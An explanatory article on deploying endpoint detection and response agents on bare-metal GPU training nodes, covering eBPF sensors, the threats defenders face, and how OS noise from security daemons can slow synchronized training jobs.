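# Endpoint detection and response on bare-metal GPU training nodes

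## What does an endpoint agent do, and how does a GPU training node differ from an ordinary server?

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is security software that runs on a computer, records what programs and users do, sends the records to a central system, and lets defenders act on the machine remotely. An endpoint is any computer on a network, from a phone to a server. In *Improving Detection of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities and Incidents on Federal Government Systems*, Young (2021) defined EDR for US federal agencies as "real-time continuous monitoring and collection of endpoint data" with rule-based analysis and automated response. Traditional antivirus software mostly compares files with a catalog of known malware, while EDR keeps a history of behavior, so an analyst can often reconstruct an intrusion even when the intruder used only the machine's own tools.

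Servers that train large AI models hold model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which are very expensive to produce. This makes the servers look like obvious candidates for endpoint detection and response (EDR), but they differ from office computers and ordinary servers in most of the ways that matter for EDR. Many also run on "bare metal", where the operating system runs directly on the hardware without a virtualization layer.

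The endpoint agent is the software that runs on the machine itself, and its sensors are the parts that collect events. This distinction follows Outflank's *EDR Internals for macOS and Linux* (2024), for which the security firm reverse-engineered some of the most popular agents. Nearly all of them collect four kinds of event: login attempts, process starts and exits, file activity and network traffic.

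### One event, from kernel to console

Linux runs code at two privilege levels. Ordinary programs run in user space, where the processor stops them from directly accessing hardware or other programs' memory. The kernel, the core of the operating system, runs in kernel space and has access to everything. When a program needs something outside its own memory, such as a file, a network connection or a second process, it makes a system call. It places the call's number and arguments in the processor's registers and executes a special instruction that switches the processor to kernel mode. The kernel checks permissions, does the work and returns a result. Almost anything an intruder does with a CPU eventually involves system calls, so the kernel is a good place for a sensor.

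An outsider who exploits a flaw in a web service may be able to make it start a shell, the program that interprets typed commands, even though the service has never had reason to start one. The system call `clone` copies the service's process, and a second call, `execve`, replaces the program in the copy with the shell. While the kernel carries out `execve`, it passes `sched_process_exec`, a tracepoint, which is a marked spot in the kernel's code where other software can attach a function. According to Aqua Security's sensor documentation page *sched_process_exec*, that function can read the new program's path, arguments and environment variables.

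Every Linux agent that Outflank examined attached to this tracepoint. Older agents attach from a kernel module, while newer ones, including Microsoft's Defender, use eBPF, a Linux facility for running small, checked programs inside the kernel. The products differed in how they monitored activity other than process starts. Only some recorded when a process was copied, and to monitor file activity, some hooked system calls while others hooked functions deeper in the kernel. As a result, two Linux EDR products can produce quite different records of the same intrusion.

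The sensor turns the kernel's data into a structured record. *Execution Monitoring*, part of the manual for the open-source sensor Tetragon, shows a full example, in which someone ran the download program curl from a shell inside a container. The record includes curl's path and arguments, the user number (0, which is root, the administrator account), the container and its image, the name of the node, and the start time to the nanosecond. It includes the same details for the parent process, a bash shell that had started 3.4 milliseconds earlier. The parent often helps distinguish suspicious activity from routine work. Administrators run curl all day, but a curl process descended from a web service is worth checking.

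Such records miss some shell activity. The security company Red Canary notes that a shell can rewrite a command before passing it to execve, in which case the sensor records only the rewritten form. Commands built into the shell never reach execve, so an intruder can use them without creating a process record, though a file or network record may remain.

A rule engine then compares each record with a list of suspicious patterns. Falco, a widely used open-source engine, comes with about 100 rules in roughly a dozen groups, according to *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026). The rule "Shell spawned by untrusted binary" in Falco's *Default Rules* fits the case above. It fires when the new process is a shell, its parent is on an editable list of programs that should not start shells, and none of several dozen exceptions applies. The exceptions, which include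 log rotation, database maintenance scripts and Nvidia's driver installer, seem to have been added after past false alarms. The alert contains the command line, the user, the terminal and a list of ancestor processes. Falco's maintainers warn that the rule can be noisy and tell operators to set aside time to tune it.

An analyst sees the alert and decides how to respond. Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* lists typical options: open a remote shell on the machine, collect a package of evidence, run a virus scan, or isolate the machine, which cuts its network connections except the one to Microsoft's service. The Linux evidence package covers open files, running processes, network connections and user accounts. It omits loaded kernel modules, which the macOS package includes and which would be very useful for investigating a root-level intrusion. Isolation is much more disruptive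 on a training node than on a laptop, because it can stop a job that spans thousands of GPUs instead of interrupting one person's work for an afternoon.

### Inside a training node

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the hardware of a GPU training node. The GPUs do nearly all the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory beside each GPU holds weights, training data and gradients, which training uses to correct the weights. The CPUs run the operating system, prepare data and queue work for the GPUs. NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between GPUs, carries traffic within the node and, in some designs, across a rack. A second fast network, often InfiniBand or a specialized form of Ethernet, connects the nodes. It supports remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets a network card read or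 write another machine's memory without a system call for each transfer.

A large job runs on many such nodes. At each training step, the GPUs combine their gradients in a collective operation such as all-reduce, which finishes only when every participating GPU has taken part. A scheduler, commonly Slurm or Kubernetes, decides which nodes a job gets. The job often runs in containers, which bundle a program with the libraries it needs. Containers share the host's kernel, so one sensor in that kernel can record events from all of them, as in the curl example.

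Users do not normally log in to GPU training nodes from outside networks. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), an earlier NIST guide to supercomputers, describes three kinds of machine that AI clusters also use. Users enter and submit jobs through login nodes, which face outside networks and work much like ordinary company servers, so ordinary security tools suit them. Compute nodes run the jobs and can number in the tens of thousands. Management nodes, open only to administrators, run the scheduler and store configurations, logs and operating system images. Some compute nodes have no local disk. A stateless node also loads its whole operating system from a central image at each boot, so system changes are lost when it restarts.

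| | Office laptop | Virtual machine | Bare-metal training node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | One person's mail, browser and documents | One service or a few | A share of a job that spans many nodes |
| Kernel and drivers | A common release | A common server release | A release that must match GPU, network and storage drivers |
| Beneath the operating system | Usually just firmware | A hypervisor, then firmware | Firmware |
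| Life of the installed system | Often years | Minutes to years | Sometimes a single job |
| Effect of a one-second pause | One user waits, if anyone notices | One service slows | The whole job may wait |

### What bare metal takes away

A hypervisor is software that divides one physical computer into virtual machines, each with its own operating system. It controls the memory of every virtual machine, so a monitoring tool at the hypervisor level can read a virtual machine's memory from outside and work out which processes are running. This technique, called introspection, is useful because an intruder with root inside the virtual machine can disable an agent there, but would also have to break the hypervisor to disable the monitoring tool.

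On bare metal, the agent depends on the same kernel that runs the training job, and that kernel is the most privileged software on the CPU apart from firmware. An intruder who gains root can stop the agent, filter its events or alter the kernel data that its sensors read. Cryptographic protections and careful configuration can make this harder, but they don't isolate the agent from the kernel.

But a node without a hypervisor also avoids two threats that Guo and Tomlinson list for AI data centers, hypervisor flaws and escapes from virtual machines. Defenders may still be able to monitor the node from two other places. Servers commonly contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate processor that administrators use to restart the machine, change its firmware and read its temperature, fan speed and power draw. Those readings come from outside the operating system but don't include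 a list of processes, and attackers can also break in through the controller. Some nodes also have a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processors, memory and operating system.

### What defenders fear, and what leaves a trace

Defenders of a training cluster worry mainly about theft of model weights, stolen accounts, intruders with root access, cryptocurrency mining, and tampering with training. A host sensor is best at detecting the early steps that many of these attacks share, such as an odd login, an unexpected shell or privilege escalation, and is much worse at detecting the theft, mining or tampering that follows.

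Stolen accounts are the attack route with the best public documentation. Leal, Wright-Hamor and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Risk in High Performance Computing Attacks*, reviewed six documented attacks on supercomputers and related systems, the oldest from the 1980s. All six compromised login nodes and SSH keys, the cryptographic keys users log in with remotely, and in one case the intruders stayed for six months before anyone noticed. The sample is small, partly old and limited to outside attackers, so it shows that the route works but not how common it is on today's GPU clusters. Process records can help detect such intrusions. Elastic's *The Linux process and session model as part of security alerting* explains how they distinguish a person typing over SSH from an automated tool using SSH. An interactive session would stand out on a compute node where only the scheduler normally starts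 work. But Leal and colleagues found attackers hard to tell from legitimate users, because researchers run experimental software that looks strange anyway. Activity on a cluster that runs one company's training jobs is probably more regular than on a university supercomputer, which would make odd behavior easier to spot.

An intruder trying to gain root often leaves traces. Falco has rules for unexpected changes of user identity, known exploits of the Linux tools sudo and pkexec, and containers that open the host's raw disks. Fast detection matters because, as Guo and colleagues warn, root on one compute node may amount to root on every system in the cluster, depending on configuration. Once the intruder has root, the agent's reports are suspect, and investigators have to rely on records it had already sent elsewhere.

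Weight theft is harder to detect. Copying a checkpoint, a saved state of the model, to an outside server involves a process, a file opening and a network connection, all of which a sensor could record if its settings allow. Trend Micro's Linux agent collects process starts and file creation by default but records file openings only in a "hypersensitive mode". Even a complete record may not be enough to identify theft, since training programs open checkpoints constantly. The useful evidence is which program read the file and where the data went. An insider who uses the approved transfer tool produces much the same events as a colleague doing legitimate work. Guo and Tomlinson add that data can leave a training facility very fast, leaving less time to respond.

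An endpoint agent can look for a cryptocurrency miner's process name and, usually, its connection to an outside server. Falco has a rule that compares process names with a list of known miners, but the rule belongs to a "sandbox" group that Falco does not load unless the operator adds it. Renaming the program also evades the rule. High GPU use would be a strong clue on an office server, but it is normal on a training node, where mining code inside an ordinary Python job could look like legitimate training.

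Tampering ranges from visible to nearly invisible. Editing the training code on the node causes file writes, but poisoning the training data before it arrives causes no unusual event there. Guo and Tomlinson also cite research on Rowhammer-style attacks against GPUs, in which repeated memory accesses flip neighboring bits and badly degrade a model's accuracy. These attacks don't have to change any files. Malicious firmware sits below the operating system and can survive a complete reinstallation of it.

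### Four sources of difficulty

The first difference is sensitivity to delay. During collective operations, a delay on one training node holds up the others. Operating systems and background software cause short interruptions, known as OS noise, that hardly matter on a laptop. An endpoint agent adds to these interruptions on a training node. Guo and colleagues observe that supercomputer users may value security only as long as it does not noticeably slow their work, and they advise operators to measure how much each tool reduces performance before accepting it.

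Compatibility is the next obstacle. Sensors attach to particular kernel functions, which vary between kernel versions. Outflank found that many vendors offer two or more versions of their Linux agent for this reason. A training node adds GPU drivers, network drivers and often a kernel module for the storage system. Guo and colleagues note that vendors design many enterprise tools for stand-alone devices, and that remotely mounted storage may disable some of them. They also note that security teams at supercomputing centers often end up writing their own tools.

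The running system on a training node can also be short-lived, even when the hardware stays in place for years. Guo and colleagues recommend clearing a compute node between jobs, and one of their methods is a reboot, which removes leftover data and many kinds of malware. On a stateless node, a reboot also removes local logs and any agent that is not part of the image, so evidence survives only if the agent sent it off the node before the reboot.

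The last difficulty is that much of the activity takes place outside the CPU. GPUs run their own programs in their own memory and exchange data over NVLink. Guo and colleagues point out that RDMA transfers that bypass the kernel also bypass the protections it enforces. A sensor in the host kernel may record that a Python process opened the GPU's device file, but that does not show which calculations the GPU then performed.

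## How much can a brief interruption on one node slow a whole training job?

An all-reduce runs at the pace of its slowest participant. If 999 nodes finish computing together and one more, called a straggler, finishes 2 milliseconds (ms) later, the 999 wait 2 ms. The job loses the same 2 ms whether the delay comes from an overheating chip, an uneven share of the work or a security agent.

Some collective operations are less sensitive to a delay on one node. Bhatele's *Lecture 17*, from a University of Maryland course on supercomputing, reproduces a classification of collectives by how their processes depend on one another. In a broadcast, for example, one process sends data to all the others, so they depend only on the sender.

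Large language models add more places to wait. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, describe three ways of dividing the work, which large jobs usually combine:

- In data parallelism, several copies of the model process different data and combine their gradients once per training step.
- In pipeline parallelism, each group of GPUs holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next group.
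- In tensor parallelism, several GPUs share each layer and exchange partial results after it.

A pause in the process controlling one GPU therefore delays the GPUs that share its layers, then the rest of the pipeline, and finally every other copy of the model.

### A small pause, multiplied

Let p be the chance that an interruption hits a given node between two synchronizations. The node's chance of escaping is 1 − p. If interruptions on different nodes are independent, all N nodes escape with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one node is late is therefore:

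1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose a training job runs on 1,000 nodes and synchronizes every 10 ms, and a background program stops each node for 2 ms every 10 seconds, at times that differ from node to node. Each node loses 0.02% of its time, which hardly anyone would notice on an ordinary server. Each node pauses in one of every 1,000 intervals, so the chance that at least one node pauses in a given interval is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. An interval with a pause takes 2 ms longer, so the average delay is about 1.26 ms per 10 ms of work. The job therefore takes roughly 12.6% longer, more than 600 times the 0.02% lost on each node.

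A job that synchronizes once a second loses much less time. At least one node pauses in almost every interval, but the pauses in an interval together delay the job by only 2 ms, or 0.2%, because the nodes wait for them in parallel. As nodes are added, the share of time lost at first grows in proportion to their number, then levels off at the length of the pause divided by the interval.

| Nodes | Loss when synchronizing every 10 ms | Every 100 ms | Every second |
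|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1.9% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 12.6% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 20% | 2% | 0.2% |

*When Scaling Fails* (Gopalan and Ali, 2026) calls this effect synchronization amplification and lists background system services among its sources. The paper says the effect becomes dominant beyond a few dozen nodes. However, that threshold depends on how long the pauses last and how often the job synchronizes.

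If every node paused at the same moment, the job would lose only 2 ms every 10 seconds, or 0.02%, regardless of the number of nodes. The nodes would do as much background work as before, but their pauses would overlap instead of delaying the job separately.

The calculation assumes that every pause lasts 2 ms and stops the node's GPUs for that whole time, that all nodes would otherwise finish together, and that the whole job synchronizes at once. For language-model training, the 10 ms column probably overstates the slowdown, because the most frequent exchanges involve only small groups of GPUs. The copies of the model combine their gradients only once per step, and a step often takes seconds. But pauses in different pipeline stages can delay the same step one after another, so a job with one-second steps could lose somewhat more than 0.2%.

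### Supercomputers had the problem first

In *The Case of the Missing Supercomputer Performance*, Petrini, Kerbyson and Pakin (2003) investigated a slowdown on ASCI Q at Los Alamos National Laboratory, then the world's second-fastest supercomputer. ASCI Q had 2,048 nodes with four processors each. On 4,096 processors, a fluid-flow program called SAGE took twice as long per cycle as their performance model predicted. The model's predictions had typically been within 10% of measured performance on other machines, so they suspected ASCI Q itself.

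SAGE was spending more than half its time in all-reduce. The team made that operation seven times faster in tests, but SAGE barely improved. This makes sense if the processors were mostly waiting for slower ones, since even a faster all-reduce can't start until the last processor is ready.

The team then gave every processor a fixed calculation that should take 1,000 seconds, with no communication. The worst-affected processor was slowed by only 2.5%, which seemed too little to explain a twofold slowdown. But when they split the calculation into 1 ms pieces and added up the delays for each node, they found a regular pattern. The resource manager, which tracks and allocates nodes, interrupted every node for 15 and 18 ms every 30 seconds. A cluster-management heartbeat took a few hundred microseconds every 125 ms. One node in each group of 32 also froze for about 335 ms once a minute.

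Much of this noise came from daemons, which are programs that run in the background. Much of an endpoint agent runs the same way. The team removed about ten daemons from all nodes, including one that answers network-monitoring queries, and halved the frequency of the resource manager's checks. They also moved some cluster-management daemons onto one node in each group of 32, and took that node and another noisy one out of the compute pool. SAGE's average processing rate was 1.75 times an estimate for the original full-size machine, and its best rate was 2.21 times that estimate.

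Petrini and colleagues also found that the most harmful kind of noise depended on the program. In a test that only synchronized, short kernel interruptions caused 66% of the loss. When the test computed for 5 ms between synchronizations, pauses longer than 18 ms caused 52% of the loss, although the total noise on the machine was the same. Training steps are much longer than 5 ms, so an agent's occasional heavy tasks, such as a full scan or an update, are probably a bigger concern than its frequent small ones.

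In *Characterizing the Influence of System Noise on Large-Scale Applications by Simulation*, Hoefler, Schneider and Lumsdaine (2010) tested the effect on a wider range of systems. They recorded noise on four kinds of large machine and fed the recordings into a simulator of parallel programs. They simulated single collective operations with up to a million processes and three scientific applications with up to 32,000. Hoefler's 2011 talk on the same work, *On System Noise and Large-Scale Applications*, reports local losses all below 0.26%, yet POP, an ocean model, slowed down more than twofold.

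The amount of noise predicted the slowdown poorly. A Cray system lost 0.02% to noise locally but slowed badly at scale, while a Blue Gene/P system lost 0.08% and showed almost no effect. The timing and length of the interruptions mattered more than their total. An agent's average CPU use, the figure an administrator would normally check, is therefore weak evidence of how much it will slow a synchronized job. Hoefler also warned that the slowdown stays very small until a system passes some threshold, so a test on half the machine can miss it.

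Two of the simulation results are more encouraging for AI training. Noise delayed one-megabyte exchanges less than single-byte ones, because the time spent sending data absorbed some of the noise. Training messages are commonly megabytes or larger. Aligning pauses across nodes, an old idea, also prevented any significant slowdown in the simulations, although Hoefler cautioned that real systems can't align them perfectly.

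### Evidence from current machines

Linux still produces long interruptions. *Detecting operating system noise with detect-detour* (Snyder, Roe and KN, 2025) describes a Hewlett Packard Enterprise tool that uses eBPF to find them. The tool records when the kernel interrupts a chosen program, for how long, and what ran instead. In one example, it monitored 128 all-reduce processes and reported four interruptions of 0.35 to 0.73 ms, caused by timers, incoming network traffic and kernel housekeeping. In another, it recorded a single 588 ms interruption by khugepaged, a kernel thread that combines small pieces of memory into larger ones.

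A 588 ms pause that didn't involve security software could delay an all-reduce by over half a second, so operators should measure a node's existing noise before blaming an agent for a slow job. Snyder and colleagues recommend starting with interruptions longer than 100 microseconds. Their examples identify sources of noise but don't measure how much each one slowed an application.

The ByteDance study gives a better idea of total losses. Lin and colleagues analyzed 3,079 language-model training jobs from January to May 2024, each using at least 128 GPUs. They used each job's recorded timings to simulate how long it would have taken if comparable operations had all run at the same speed. By this estimate, stragglers wasted 10.4% of the GPU-hours, and 42.5% of jobs ran at least 10% slower than they could have.

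Most of this waste had little to do with background software. In 39.3% of jobs, most of the slowdown came from the last pipeline stage, which often had more work than the others. Differences in training text length affected another 21.4%. Faulty or badly configured machines accounted for most of the slowdown in only 1.7% of straggling jobs, but those jobs took about three times as long as they should have.

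These results don't rule out a slowdown from endpoint agents. The recordings didn't include CPU work, so the simulation missed some delays in starting GPU operations. The researchers also discarded jobs where the simulated and actual times differed by more than 5%, which could have excluded jobs with heavy CPU interference. ByteDance ran regular health checks and gave large jobs their own servers, so its nodes probably had less interference than many.

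Garbage collection, Python's automatic clearing of unused memory, comes closest to the worked example. It can stop a worker for hundreds of milliseconds, which keeps the program from starting new GPU work in the forward pass, where the model computes its predictions. Workers normally collect garbage at different times, and each pause blocks the whole job. ByteDance's engineers turned off automatic collection and made all workers collect together every 500 steps, which improved performance by 12.6% on a job with 128 data-parallel groups. The worked example's figure is also 12.6%, but this is a coincidence, since these pauses were much longer and less frequent.

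ByteDance leaves the aligned version off by default, because a job can run out of memory if it collects garbage too rarely, and the right schedule differs from job to job. A security agent would be even harder to align, because it has to respond to suspicious events when they happen. Operators could still schedule its scans, updates and status checks for the same moment on every node.

On GPU supercomputers, the network may cause more variation than the operating system. For their 2026 conference paper *The Case of the Elusive Application Performance on Production GPU Supercomputers*, Wei, Pradeep and Bhatele repeatedly ran four applications on 64 nodes of two US supercomputers, Perlmutter and Frontier, over about four months. Performance varied by up to 1.4 times across identical runs of nanoGPT, a language-model training program, on Perlmutter. It varied by up to 2.6 times for DeepCAM,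 a climate-image model, on Frontier, with some outliers beyond that.

Nearly all the variation came from communication, especially all-reduce. In DeepCAM's slowest runs on Frontier, all-reduce took up to 24 times as long as in the fastest. The number of slow GPUs in a job hardly predicted its speed. Traffic from other users was a better predictor, at least for AMG2023, an equation solver. It ran at least 7% slower on Perlmutter when a few heavy users together occupied more than 300 nodes.

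Wei and colleagues mentioned OS noise as a known cause of variation but did not measure it separately. Time in all-reduce can include waiting for a late partner as well as moving data, which is why noise on ASCI Q at first looked like a communication problem. DeepCAM's run times also correlated only weakly with the network counters, so delays inside the nodes could account for some of its variation.

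Meta has direct evidence that CPU scheduling matters in training. In *Accelerating AI training fleets with sched_ext*, Lu, Andrei and Somaru (2025) described replacing the standard Linux scheduler, which decides which program runs on each CPU core, across a fleet of tens of thousands of GPUs. Their replacement gives priority to the threads that supply the GPUs with work, and it raised the use of the GPUs' computing units by 9% on certain types of model. In the slides *Accelerating distributed AI training with sched_ext*, Andrei, Lu and colleagues put the saving across the fleet at about 4% of accelerator capacity.

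The 4% figure is evidence that CPU delays can waste a meaningful amount of GPU time, even at a company with many performance engineers. It doesn't estimate how much an endpoint agent would slow training, because most of the competition for CPU time came from the training system's own software, which can create hundreds of threads for loading and transforming data and over a thousand for remote requests.

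### Can a GPU hide a CPU delay?

GPUs often keep working while a CPU thread is stopped. The CPU sends them small programs called GPU kernels (unrelated to the Linux kernel) and can queue many of them without waiting for each to finish. If the queue holds 5 ms of work, a 2 ms interruption to the CPU thread may not delay the GPU. This is a good reason to doubt predictions for GPU training that are based on ASCI Q, where the CPUs did the calculations themselves.

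The loss in the worked example is smaller when the GPUs have work queued. With 1.5 ms of work in every queue, each 2 ms pause would leave the GPU idle for only 0.5 ms, and the loss would fall from 12.6% to about 3.2%. With 2 ms or more queued, there would be no loss. A garbage-collection pause of several hundred milliseconds is much more likely to empty the queue.

The protection varies within a single training step. Andrei and colleagues show a recording from a real job with two phases. In one, the GPU had so much work that it fell behind the CPU, which left time to absorb an interruption. In the other, the GPU finished each kernel quickly and spent most of its time waiting for the next. Engineers call this launch-bound work, because the speed at which the CPU launches GPU kernels limits the job. Interrupting the launching thread during this phase leaves the GPU idle, and other GPUs wait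 for it at the next synchronization.

Communication can also depend on the CPU, even when the GPU has plenty of calculations left. Communication libraries often use CPU threads to manage transfers between nodes, and interrupting one of these threads can delay data that other GPUs need. Meta's scheduler puts threads for communication monitoring and signaling in its highest-priority group. *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (2026) tested an extreme case by making several processes share one CPU core. The core could launch only one communication kernel at a time, so GPUs that should have started together started one after another.

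Training software can tolerate some communication delays by continuing to calculate during a transfer. Lin and colleagues found that exchanges between copies of the model overlapped heavily with computation, while many exchanges between pipeline stages did not. A model that can compute one more layer during a transfer may therefore be much less sensitive to an agent than another model on the same nodes.

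*When CPU Noise Slows Down GPU Inference*, a small experiment by a developer who writes as 云微, measured the effect on one GPU. It ran a small language model, Qwen3 0.6B, and used eBPF to record each GPU kernel launch, scheduler switch and interrupt. Each token (a word or part of one) required about 950 launches, sent in a burst of less than 100 microseconds.

On an otherwise quiet machine, scheduler switches accounted for about 1.2% of the run time. They occurred between only 62 of more than 51,000 pairs of consecutive launches, but the typical delay was about 15 ms. Interrupts took less than 0.03% of the time, partly because they rarely occurred during a burst. Heavy CPU load slowed the model by 8.8%, and CPU, disk and network load together slowed it by 20.5%.

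| Load on the machine | Slowdown of the model |
|---|---|
| Network traffic | 2.8% |
| Disk writes | None |
| CPU work on every core | 8.8% |
| All of these together | 20.5% |
| CPU work, with the model kept to four cores at higher priority | 1.9% |

Most of these runs lasted only a few seconds, and the model ran slightly faster with the disk load than without it, so small differences probably mean little. The artificial load was also much heavier than an endpoint agent should normally produce. Because the model ran on a single GPU, the experiment can't show how delays are amplified across nodes. It is mainly useful for showing that a busy CPU can slow a job even when the model runs on a GPU. The post also credits Meta's work with gains of 5–20%, but Meta's own slides and abstract give the 4% and 9% figures.

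### Reserving cores for the agent

GPU nodes have spare CPU cores, which is a big advantage over ASCI Q. Perlmutter's GPU nodes have 64 cores for four GPUs, and ByteDance's servers have a few hundred for eight. A background program can often run on an idle core without interrupting training. On ASCI Q, the unexpected slowdown appeared only when SAGE used all four processors on each node. According to Petrini and colleagues, leaving one processor idle on each node raised the machine's total processing rate by 87%.

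Operators can create this separation deliberately through core isolation, assigning training threads to one set of cores and reserving a few others for the operating system and its daemons. The `isolcpus` setting keeps the Linux scheduler from placing ordinary tasks on the training cores, and `nohz_full` reduces regular timer interruptions there. Operators also need to direct hardware interrupts to the reserved cores. Assigning the training program to certain cores doesn't alone keep other programs off them. That may explain why the Qwen3 test still had almost 20 times as many scheduler switches as the quiet machine, even after assigning cores had removed 96% of those caused by the CPU load.

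Raising the application's priority is a weaker form of protection. Petrini and colleagues summarize earlier work on an IBM supercomputer, which found that giving applications priority over daemons reduced the longer interruptions. Raising the priority further also reduced short ones, but could hang the system when the application depended on a lower-priority kernel task.

Reserved cores suit the part of the agent that runs as a daemon. The daemon can spend half a second compressing a batch of records on a reserved core while training continues on the others. Reserving two cores on a 128-core server takes away 1.6% of its CPU capacity, but slows the job by less than that if those cores were mostly idle.

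But core isolation can't move a hook, the function that a sensor attaches to a kernel event, to another core. When a training thread makes a system call with a hook attached, the kernel runs the hook on the same core, and the thread can't continue until it returns. Snyder and colleagues ran their tool's main Python program on a separate core, number 255, but the tool's eBPF functions still had to run on whichever core the kernel interrupted the application.

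How much a hook slows training therefore depends on how often the training program triggers it. A hook on process creation should rarely affect a training loop, which may run for hours without starting a new program. A hook on every file opening could slow the threads that load data, and one on network activity could slow traffic that goes through the kernel. Tracing the launches themselves can add more overhead, and 云微 puts the overhead of the Qwen3 test's tracer at 1–5%.

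Hooks may cause less amplification than a daemon's random pauses. If every node runs the same training code with the same sensor, the hooks tend to add similar delays at similar points in each step. A 0.5% delay on every node would then slow the job by about 0.5%, because no node waits for another. One node's delay could still hold up the others when nodes handle different files, or when a hook occasionally takes much longer than usual.

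With some security features, the hook waits for a reply from the daemon. An on-access virus scanner, for example, can make a program wait while the daemon checks the file being opened. Confining that daemon to one busy core could make the wait longer, so operators who reserve cores for an agent should check whether it only records events or also makes programs wait for a decision.

Even a well-confined daemon shares some hardware with the training job. Andrei and colleagues report that CPU frequency falls as more cores become busy, and that each memory access takes longer when memory is used more heavily. A large scan on reserved cores could slow the training threads in both ways without interrupting them.

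### Testing an agent at full scale

None of these studies tested a commercial endpoint agent in a large training job, though a vendor or operator may have published such a test elsewhere. The figures from ASCI Q, ByteDance and Meta can't substitute for that test because they come from other kinds of interference, on systems with different workloads and amounts of spare CPU capacity.

My best guess from the available evidence is that a quiet, well-confined agent slows a job with long steps only a little, while an agent that scans at random times on the cores that launch GPU work slows a job much more.

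A useful test would run the same job on the same nodes with the agent on and with it off, and compare the slowest steps as well as the average.

The test would also need many repetitions. The run time of nanoGPT on Perlmutter varies by up to 1.4 times for reasons unrelated to an agent, so comparing one run with an agent to one without could easily hide a 3% loss or suggest one that doesn't exist. Meta handled a similar problem by switching its scheduler on for some attempts at a job and off for others. It also compared attempts with identical settings to learn how much they differed anyway. The same method would work for an endpoint agent, provided the test job is as large as the real one and runs long enough to include the agent's scans and updates.

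## How does an eBPF sensor watch a node, and what does it cost?

Linux has long had a built-in audit system, usually called auditd after the daemon that collects its records. Its weaknesses explain much of the interest in eBPF. *Ellipsis* (2022), a paper on auditing real-time computers, describes how the system works. When a program makes a system call, the kernel compares the call with the administrator's rules. If a rule matches, the kernel writes a record to a memory buffer before letting the program continue. Daemons later move the records to user space for storage and analysis.

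Each of these steps can slow a job. In *DenyRoot*, Holanda Rusu (2026) of the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) lists the main problems. The kernel checks every system call against the rules, even calls that match none. Processor cores compete for the lock on a buffer, and a core does no useful work while it waits. Writing records to disk and sending them over the network take more time, and the records may compete with the program's own messages. If the buffer fills, the kernel holds the program inside its system call until auditd makes room.

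According to *Ellipsis*, a full buffer can instead cause records to be lost. Either result is possible because Linux lets administrators choose how long a system call waits before the kernel gives up on a record. On a training node, a long wait can hold up the whole job, while lost records leave a gap in the evidence, probably when the node is busiest. *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (2023) classes Linux's audit system and the tracing tools Sysdig and LTTng among the designs that put speed first.

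CSCS wanted a replacement with fewer locks, little or no writing to disk, and fewer but more useful events. It chose eBPF.

### How eBPF turns a kernel event into a record

An eBPF sensor consists of small programs that run in the kernel and a daemon in user space. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026) describes how the kernel loads these programs. A developer first compiles the program to bytecode, instructions for a simple virtual processor. The daemon then submits the bytecode to the kernel, which normally requires root-level privileges and so makes the daemon itself a target. Before the program can run, the kernel's verifier rejects it if it could loop forever, could access memory outside its bounds, or is too complex. The kernel translates an accepted program into the processor's own instructions and attaches it to a hook.

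Suppose the hook is on file opens. Whenever a program on the node opens a file, the kernel runs the eBPF program on the same core. The eBPF program can read the file's path, the process and the user, and compare them with settings the daemon has stored in a map, a table in kernel memory. If the event doesn't match, the eBPF program ends and nothing leaves the kernel. If it matches, the eBPF program writes a record into a ring buffer, a fixed-size area of memory that the daemon keeps emptying. The daemon adds details such as the parent process, may apply further rules, and sends an alert or a log entry off the node.

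Sensors use four main types of hook. A tracepoint exists only where kernel developers have placed one, while a kprobe can attach to almost any kernel function but usually works by interrupting the processor. A newer type, fentry, also attaches to kernel functions but avoids the interrupt. An LSM hook is a point where the kernel checks whether to allow an action, so a program there can refuse it. Programs on the other three types mostly observe, and although they can kill the offending process, the action may already have happened.

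*A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) measured how much CPU time each type adds. The study ran three workloads in containers on a 24-core server: 50,000 web connections, 50,000 new files and 50,000 process starts.

| Hook | Can refuse the action | Added CPU time, web connections | New files | Process starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
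| Tracepoint | No | 1.43% | 8.63% | 1.22% |
| Kprobe | No | 1.66% | 9.10% | 1.30% |
| Fentry | No | 0.76% | 8.12% | 1.15% |
| LSM hook | Yes | 0.89% | 7.27% | 1.13% |

The workload affected overhead far more than the choice of hook did. Creating files caused high overhead with every hook type, partly because the kernel does more work when it creates a file. The system-call hooks also had to inspect 100,000 file openings to find the 50,000 that created a file, while the LSM hook ran only for those 50,000.

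The figures for the first three types are also incomplete, because a hook at the start of an operation can't record whether the kernel allowed it, and a second hook is needed at the end. When Houssel and colleagues attached fentry programs beside the LSM hooks and added the second hook, the overhead in the file test rose from 7.01% to 10.01%. An LSM program that runs after all other security checks needs only one hook, so it recorded both the request and the outcome with the least overhead.

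### Falco, Tetragon and Tracee

The open-source tools Falco, Tetragon and Tracee all use eBPF, but they divide the work between the kernel and user space differently.

| | Falco | Tetragon | Tracee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main hooks | Tracepoints for system calls | LSM hooks, kprobes, tracepoints and functions in user programs | LSM hooks, kprobes, fentry and tracepoints |
| Where it filters | The kernel side selects system calls, and the rules run in user space | Mostly in the kernel, by function argument, program or container | In the kernel, by process, container or user |
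| Can it block? | No, it raises alerts | Yes | No, it focuses on detection |

The entries for Tetragon's and Tracee's hooks and filters are based on Houssel and colleagues. *eBPF-PATROL* (2025), which presents a competing tool, lists both Falco and Tracee as lacking real-time enforcement.

Tetragon's developers advertise filtering in the kernel as a main advantage, since only relevant events reach the daemon. Falco's maintainers are more cautious, because a kernel filter can slow the application and can use only a system call's raw arguments.

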